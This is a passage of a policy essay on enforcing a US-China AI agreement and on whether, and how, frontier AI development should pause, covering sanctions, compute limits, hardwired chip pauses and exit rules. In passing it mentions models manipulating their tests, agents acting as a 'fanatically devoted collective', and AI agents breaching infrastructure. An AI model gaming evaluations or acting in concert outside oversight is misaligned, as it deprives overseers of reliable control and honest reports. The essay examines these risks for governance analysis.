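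The threat to restart the race can also fail. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, Gan's formula would value it at 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while standing aside would be worth at least zero. The United States would then prefer to let China go ahead, and China would know it. When Gan puts his scenario's own risks into the game, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, until month 10.4. When he lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, the agreement fails almost immediately at the baseline cost, because avoiding a race is worth less. Persuading governments that AI is dangerous is therefore necessary for an agreement but not enough to keep it in force. They would also need a way to punish cheating that was less dangerous to themselves than resuming the race.

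### Trade pressure

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Unlike a threat to restart the AI race, this one could be carried out without making AI more dangerous. It could also encourage China to join the deal as well as comply with it. Trade restrictions helped bring countries into the agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals.

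That precedent worked because most of the world had already joined the agreement. Here one country would be threatening its only real rival. China could also retaliate, since American negotiators are still pressing it over rare earths and other critical minerals. The two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond its expiry on 10 November. Washington already uses its leverage to get China to buy farm goods, and each threat over AI would compete with its aims on farm goods and minerals.

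Chinese commentators have a different objection. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among them that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Some evidence supports this. Beijing told its companies to pause orders for Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had agreed to sell them, and Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced-chip market had fallen from about 95% to effectively zero. But Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", and Beijing would hardly ask for high-bandwidth memory if it could make enough itself. The threat of more curbs is probably strongest now and will weaken as Chinese suppliers improve.

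### Shared benefits

The United States could instead offer China an incentive to join. Looser chip controls are the obvious choice because China has asked for them, but they would undermine the agreement. In one of Gan's variations, China has more compute of its own and relies on diffusion for 41% of its progress instead of 81%. The last month at which cooperation can hold then falls from month 18.9 to month 2.5.

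Halving diffusion would lengthen China's catch-up time by about three months, and slowing its own research by a quarter would add about one and a half months. Washington therefore has a reason to keep or even tighten its restrictions during a pause. Beijing would see this as proof that the pause was meant to keep China behind.

Sharing what AI produces would be safer than sharing the means of producing it. The United States could offer access to models for medicine and industry, lower tariffs on other goods, or chips installed in data centres that both countries monitor. But the United States could later withdraw access, so China would want guarantees, and an American president could not easily bind the next one. Joint safety research is a better start because it also benefits the country that shares it, and Gan's example suggests it could extend an agreement by more than six months.

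### Sanctions

Sanctions would punish a proven violation after both countries had joined. In principle, the two could agree beforehand on a list of automatic penalties, so that neither government had to find the political will to act during a crisis. Sanctions could also be gradual. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Banks then treat transactions with those countries more cautiously, without anyone having to prove that a particular payment was criminal.

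Sanctions tend to work slowly, though, and a country that expected to win decisive power within a year might accept them. They would also threaten China more than the United States, because the United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips, and few countries could afford to sanction the United States. If Beijing believed that only its own violations would be punished, it would have less reason to sign. If either side broke the agreement, a fairer penalty would be to release the other from some of its obligations, such as a limit on new chips, in proportion to the breach.

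### Threats against a rival's projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to giving one country dominance through superintelligence. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb a data centre. Unlike Gan's restart threat, sabotage would slow the cheat without adding a second dangerous programme.

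The states would still have to find the project, and the most worrying kind would be spread over sites that inspectors had missed. They would also need to agree, at least tacitly, on how close to dominance a project could get before they acted. Otherwise, ordinary commercial training could look like a bid for dominance, and a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to strike might strike first. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

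AI accidents make this worse. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A country that relied on threats of sabotage would therefore especially need a working channel for communicating about incidents. It seems better to leave sabotage as an unstated possibility than to write it into an agreement whose inspectors need access to the buildings that would be targeted.

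### Whether trust matters

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries don't need trust or shared values, only agreement about catastrophe. She would have them agree on warning signs rather than on how fast AI may advance. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. When they appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Cheating could remain possible, as long as it was easy enough to detect and the consequences were serious enough to deter it.

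The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, similarly writes that an agreement requires "mutual self-interest", not mutual trust. Xiao argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Gan's arithmetic also supports this view, since a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a cheat in his example. Trust would still help, because two governments that believed each other's declarations would need less monitoring and would be less likely to treat a faulty sensor as a breakout.

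The harder problem for Wagman's proposal is deciding when each country must stop. The leading country would normally reach each warning sign before the other. If each country had to stop only when its own models showed the signs, the United States would lose its lead by stopping while China kept going. If both had to stop as soon as either reached a sign, China would be stuck about six months behind.

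### Second place

Chinese negotiators have reason to fear the second version. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American commentator recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis building up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Trump has encouraged the same fear by saying that "whoever wins SI wins".

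In an example from Gan's model, each country expects half of the control over AI if they race. If the United States expected 60%, China would gain less from a pause and more from a secret breakout, and the last month at which cooperation could hold would fall from 18.9 to 2.9. If the United States expected only 45%, it would rise to month 25.7. So a pause that preserved American dominance would be the least stable kind, even if China could be persuaded to sign it.

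Letting China catch up during the agreement would create the opposite problem, because countries with closer capabilities have less time to respond to each other's breakouts. The United States would also have to give up the lead that Bessent says it must keep. A compromise might set an end date for the pause, limit both countries' new chips, and promise China a share of the benefits regardless of its rank. China would still be second for a while, but it would know for how long. Chinese leaders haven't said publicly whether that would be enough.

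### How far the present talks can go

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump is more willing to permit talks because he is confident in the American lead.

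The November understanding fits McGuire's view, because it was unwritten and required neither side to give anything up. But he was judging the relationship as it stood in the autumn of 2026, and it can change. In under seven months the two governments went from no official talks on AI to discussing it at three summits, and a fourth is expected in December at the G20 meeting in Miami. A frightening accident could make further agreement possible, or it could end the talks if one side took it for an attack.

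In the meantime they could act on the promises they have already made. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. They could also agree on what counts as an incident, require companies to report incidents, and rehearse calling each other about an invented one, such as an American AI agent inside a Chinese hospital's network. If either government then learned of a real incident from the newspapers, that would show the channel did not work, long before anything more ambitious depended on it.

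If a pause ever began, the earliest sign of failure might be a shrinking response window while both sides were still complying. The parties could have their technical staff publish an estimate of the window every few months and agree beforehand on a minimum. If the estimate fell below that minimum, they would have to pay for faster detection, cut the number of chips in use, or move up the date when both could restart.

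## Deciding whether to pause until there is agreement

Negotiators would need years to agree on a limit and set up inspections to check compliance, while companies release new frontier models every few months. Governments therefore also have to decide what developers may do in the meantime. One option is to stop training more capable models until there is an agreement. Several of the best-known calls for restraint reject that option, although news reports often describe them as calls for a pause.

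### Four positions

The first prominent call for a pause, in March 2023, was modest. An open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, but no major lab stopped.

The most demanding position now is to stop until scientists and the public agree that it is safe to go on. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and with people in control, and the public strongly supports it. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty to halt frontier training, and the MIRI draft shows how restrictive such a treaty might have to be. US Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded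 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are also promoting a bill that would ban new AI computing capacity in the United States and related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

Others want to build the means to pause before deciding whether to use them. Anthropic took this position in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which warned about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can design and build its own successors, and said the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to Channels Television's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). The same week, OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace and that democratic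 governments must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

By late July many employees of both companies had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

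On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI development to be paced. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

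After Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, urged slower AI development, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. The Business Times collected these replies in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour.

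The fourth position is that nobody should slow down, and people hold it for different reasons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), Trump said that American law already punishes companies for damage their products cause and that the country has to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the doomsday scenarios unfounded. Yann LeCun doubts that systems built on language models will ever rival human intelligence. Nick Bostrom stresses the people who would die during a delay.

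The case for a full pause has four premises: that the risk of continuing exceeds any limit a government could defend, that more time would reduce that risk, that a pause would hold, and that it would prevent more harm than it caused. Someone who rejects one of them may still have good reason to support pacing, which is less demanding.

### Whether the risk is already too high

Altman told Fortune that it would be "unacceptable" to run something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Almost anyone who accepts that figure would agree that the world is far above the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. But a government that rejects the figure could still find it hard to show that the world is under the ceiling. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that Evan Hubinger is right about a risk of roughly 1% a year, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Its estimate is then 1%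 of 1%, or 1 in 10,000 a year. To say that the world is under the ceiling, it would have to be more than 99% sure that he is wrong.

LeCun is about that sure. The newspaper To Vima reports that he has compared the intelligence of AI models to a cat's. If he is right, nobody needs a pause, but a government would need a reason to trust his judgement and disregard nearly everyone else's.

A sceptic could object that if a credence of 1% were enough to justify a halt, any sufficiently alarming prophecy would justify one. That is a fair objection to acting on unsupported prophecies, but here the warnings come from people who build the systems, and in surveys of AI researchers the typical answer is at least 5%, though for a broader outcome and a longer period. An outsider would seem to need a much better argument than "experts disagree" to justify a credence below 1%.

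The objection about timing is harder to answer. Hubinger himself does not think that current models could cause extinction, so the premise is about models that don't exist yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore propose specifying in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. They would push companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI only if AI crossed one of these thresholds. They are not certain that the benefits of even this would outweigh the drawbacks.

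Their plan depends on somebody noticing the threshold in time. By their own figures, AI's abilities double about every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If a government took nine months to get from the first warning to an enforced rule, models would by then be about 2.4 times as capable in software and 3.5 times as capable in cybersecurity. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. So waiting is reasonable only if the thresholds are low enough to allow for a slow response, and thresholds that low might soon amount to a pause.

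### Whether time would reduce the risk

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra time a pause would give. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, better testing, and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model).

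Some critics of a pause think that halting capabilities would also halt safety research, because the most useful safety work always needs the newest model. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they mostly wrote theory and ran toy experiments.

Amodei's gold mine argument is a good answer for the first year or two of a pause, because researchers have hardly exhausted the models they already have. It gets weaker as the pause goes on, because failures that occur only in much more capable systems will not show up in today's. After some years, researchers would mostly be confirming what they knew. The value of extra research time therefore supports a pause of a few years better than one of several decades. An advocate of a longer pause would have to believe that the missing piece is theoretical, so that more powerful models would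 not help researchers find it.

Beliefs about how much time would help also rest on faith at present. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

If factories kept producing chips during a pause, developers would have far more of them when it ended and could make up for lost time, undoing part of the gain from pausing. A reader of the blog AI Impacts suggests that AI may be especially prone to this because its progress may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models, while progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself.

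The size of the jump depends on how far more chips speed up research. Gan's model assumes that chips double every six months and that four times as many chips make research twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. Suppose the dangerous stage is 12 months away at full speed, and developers stop for 24 months. They would resume four times as fast as they left off, so they would finish the remaining work T months after the pause ended, where

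4 × (2<sup>T/12</sup> − 1) = 1

T is about 3.9 months, so the pause would have delayed the dangerous stage by 16 months instead of 24, and it would have squeezed the last year of work, when people most need time to react, into four months. Researchers would still have had two years to prepare. But the pause would work much better if the stock of chips stayed constant, because the delay would then last the full 24 months and the last year of work would still take a year. A pause on training without a limit on chips is therefore poorly designed. Sanders's bill is blunt, but it does address this problem within the United States. It would not restrict training on existing chips or building in China.

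### Whether a pause would hold

A company can easily pause alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic conceded in June that this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says rival labs face the same dilemma as rival countries.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts scientific rivals with commercial ones. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on limits for the new research on recombinant DNA. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. AI researchers may resemble the biologists, but their employers face competitive pressure like Boeing's. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also break antitrust rules. Amodei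 wants an exemption for specific kinds of coordination. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for one before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Between countries, the main worry is that China would catch up. In Gan's model, China would need about 12 months to close a six-month gap, because it would have less to copy as it caught up. The US could therefore pause alone for about a year before losing its lead. A joint pause needs the inspections described earlier, and the same model suggests that policing one would get harder as chips accumulated.

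The Washington Free Beacon objects that treaties of this kind don't work. There were five recognised nuclear powers when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The Free Beacon credits American military protection, rather than the treaty, with keeping allies such as Japan and South Korea from acquiring it too.

The treaty's record is better than this suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003, three years before its first test. So the treaty failed mainly with countries that stayed outside it. The Free Beacon is probably right that protection explains much of the treaty's success, and an AI pause would have no equivalent to offer. A pause could also survive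 fewer failures, since one government with a superintelligence might matter more than a ninth nuclear power. But only two countries now have to be persuaded.

### What the companies did

OpenAI had already paused on its own, but only for a few weeks. After the Hugging Face breach, which Altman called the first security failure he had felt "viscerally", it stopped its largest training run to tighten security and run more tests, then resumed.

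After September the companies mostly slowed down in minor ways. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the labs have trade secrets to protect and do not show evaluators everything an employee would see.

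Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety projects. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company will wait 14 days after training a new model before using its output to improve later ones. It has also delayed deploying one top model internally.

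Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. For the speed limit, he has in mind a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. If a new generation of models takes about six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait by about half, assuming no useful work is done during the wait. Some surely would be, so the actual delays would be shorter.

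These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but six weeks is only about an eighth of a year, and Amodei said that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Punto Informatico points out that Anthropic and its competitors have also kept announcing more powerful models. The companies can truthfully say that they promised only to pace development, not to stop it. But METR found in November that development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before, so any pacing has not yet made progress slow. An American law has a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it.

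### A pause built into the chips

If companies will not stop and inspectors cannot watch every data centre, governments could change the hardware. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explain it to Nautilus. The plan would run roughly as follows:

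1. The United States and China agree to pause, on condition that each can verify that the other has paused.
2. Governments register the existing chips, and inspectors check that the owners are not using them for training.
3. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips, which can run a finished model but are of no practical use for training a new one.
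4. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.

During a pause, people could still use existing AI, and companies could still sell it. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Holliday, Fithian and an economist colleague, adds that states could keep some training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

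The plan relies on the equipment coming from only a few companies. Even ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. *AI breakout time* argues that inspectors can trace $400 million machines much more easily than $40,000 chips. PauseAI's *Building the pause button* notes that ASML's machines already have remote kill switches, installed mostly in case China invades Taiwan.

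The most restrictive kind of chip already exists. The Toronto startup Taalas etches a finished model permanently into silicon, and *Hardwired* reports that its first product runs one of Meta's small models at about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. Such chips sell poorly while better models appear every few months. A pause would remove that problem and so create a market for hardware that enforces the pause.

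The scheme also deals with the jump at the end of an ordinary pause, because chips that can train models would become scarcer every year. The proposal acknowledges several weaknesses. Countries might hide existing chips without a thorough census. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience. The companies whose models everybody had to use could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

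Fithian is optimistic about the census because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities so they can claim deductions. This argument is persuasive for American companies, but smuggled chips and military chips do not appear in tax records.

Training efficiency is a bigger problem. Fithian says that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months, which would be hard to hide. The table shows how many chips it would take to repeat that run in the same time if efficiency kept improving at the rates discussed earlier.

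| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100,000 | 12,500 | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3 times | 100,000 | 3,700 | 410 | 2 |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | Less than 1 |

Even if efficiency improves at the slowest rate, a small company's stock of old chips could be enough to train an Astra within ten years. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every pause policy breaks down once the training runs it has to catch are too small to police. The authors reply that cheats would have to go well beyond Astra to gain anything, and that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly efficiency improves. A pause would also slow that improvement, since researchers could no longer test new methods at scale. But many improvements come from small experiments, so ten years looks optimistic without restrictions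 on research, and nobody knows how to verify compliance with such restrictions.

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model, so chips that are bad at training could still do it while a few hidden chips made the updates. Chips that run only approved models would prevent this, and chips with the model etched in would do so most reliably. But even one of these, the Taalas chip, would allow a little training, because it can store small add-ons that adjust the model.

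### What a pause would cost

The greatest harm from a pause could be the deaths it fails to prevent. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 90 million people die every 18 months. If superintelligence would have saved all of them immediately, an 18-month pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.1 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive. That is about a ninth of the risk Hubinger estimates. If the risk were only 0.1%, even eliminating it would not justify a pause of that length on these terms, unless future generations also counted.

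Much of the benefit would remain during a pause, though. Rodriguez argues that people have barely begun to use today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. A pause would also hurt business less than the word "pause" suggests. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell by 3% and Intel's by 6%, but analysts told the Los Angeles Times that companies would keep serving customers with existing models, and one analyst expected no material slowdown in growth. A ten-year pause would surely cost much more, because investors have paid for chips expecting better models.

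Trump and Amodei both raise another objection, that China might get ahead. If China joined the pause and inspectors could verify it, this would be the same worry as whether the pause would hold. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable without saying whether he would still oppose one that included everybody, and asks him to answer. If the only objection is that China might get ahead, a verified joint pause should resolve it.

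A pause would concentrate power by keeping the leading companies ahead, and this drawback seems the hardest to avoid. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation, control what it looks like, and so prevent competition. Chinese scholars were equally suspicious in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at nearly $1 trillion only days before it called for a pause.

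A bad motive would not make the argument wrong, but a pause would affect competition in the same way whatever the motive. The rules could let trailing companies train up to the leader's level, which would preserve competition but also create more organisations able to make a dangerous mistake. Or they could hold every company at its existing level and regulate the leaders' prices, as governments do with electricity networks. The second design seems safer to me because it relies on price regulation, which regulators understand. But it would still give someone the authority to decide who may train AI, and Fist and colleagues warn against any new regulatory apparatus that a few companies could capture. An unrestricted race could also concentrate power, since the winner might be the only one with a superintelligence, so that risk is a reason against a pause only if the alternative is slower and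 better-regulated progress.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggests relying on product liability instead of such an authority. Liability works for harms that leave someone to sue, but extinction would leave no one. Amodei wants companies to remain liable but thinks liability is not enough by itself.

### How a pause could end

A joint pause until there is agreement needs a chip register, inspectors, penalties and the consent of the US and Chinese governments, which is most of what a full agreement would need. The main thing it leaves out is a number for the tolerable risk of extinction. Leaving that out makes a pause easier to sign, as it does for a compute cap, but somebody will still have to settle on a number when deciding whether the risk is low enough to restart.

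The *Statement on Superintelligence* would make that decision depend on scientific consensus and public support, but it gives no procedure for recognising either. If the UN's 40-member scientific panel had to declare the consensus, one member could prolong the pause under a unanimity rule, five under a 90% rule, and 14 under a two-thirds rule. AI researchers are far apart, with the middle half of those surveyed in 2024 putting the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment between 1% and 25%. For nine in ten respondents to put it below 1%, nearly two-thirds of all respondents would have to lower their estimates. Public support might come no faster, since a majority of the Australians surveyed would accept a delay of 50 years.

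Some people will regard this as a strength, because they think nobody should build superintelligence unless scientists agree that it is safe. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a ban that is unlikely ever to be repealed. Its supporters would do better to call it a ban, since governments asked to accept a temporary measure will want to know who can make it permanent.

Governments could withhold consent to end a pause for reasons unrelated to safety. A state using the time to build its own chip industry would gain from each extra year. Another might exchange its vote for trade concessions. At present, the United States and China are withholding consent even to begin a pause. Trump rejected the slowdown, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

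A pause that nobody has the means to lift tends to last only until one party walks out. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, inspections or an agreed way to end the pause. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. In July 1974, by contrast, leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference could consider the hazards. The conference met at Asilomar seven months later and replaced the pause with precautions matched to the danger of each type of experiment. The biologists knew from the start what would end their pause, and they could rank experiments by risk, whereas nobody can yet reliably rank AI models that way.

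| Exit rule | Who can prolong the pause | Who can end it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | A minority of scientists or voters | Nobody, short of leaving | No procedure for declaring a consensus |
| Both powers agree to restart | Either power | Both together | Consent becomes something to sell |
| Fixed date | Nobody | The calendar | The date has no connection with safety |
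| Fixed term, renewed if both agree | Both together | Either power | Lapses when relations are worst |
| Estimated risk falls below a limit | Pessimistic assessors | Optimistic assessors | Estimates differ a hundredfold |
| Agreed measures are in place | Whoever delays the measures | Both, by finishing them | AI may still be unsafe |

The last rule is the most practical, at least for a first pause. The AI Futures Project describes its proposed mandatory pause as a stopgap that would last only until governments have put in place measures that allow training to resume. The two powers could list such measures before pausing: a chip register that accounts for 95% of production, evaluators inside every frontier company, a working incident channel, and a rule for averaging assessors' estimates. Inspectors could check each of these, and neither scientists nor voters would have to agree on the probability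 of extinction.

Such a list would show that governments were ready to supervise frontier training, but not that the next model was safe. Training should therefore restart in steps, under a compute cap that rises by a fixed amount each year and that the parties can freeze if a model fails its tests. A final deadline, perhaps three years after the pause begins, would deter either government from stalling. If the measures were still unfinished by then, training would restart under the lowest cap. The United States and China would then lose less if they failed to agree, and neither could use the end of the pause to start a race.

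Both governments could tell fairly early whether the arrangement was working. If, after a year, the register was still incomplete or companies had moved their safety staff back to building models, the pause would be using up time without reducing the risk, and the parties would have two years left to fix it.
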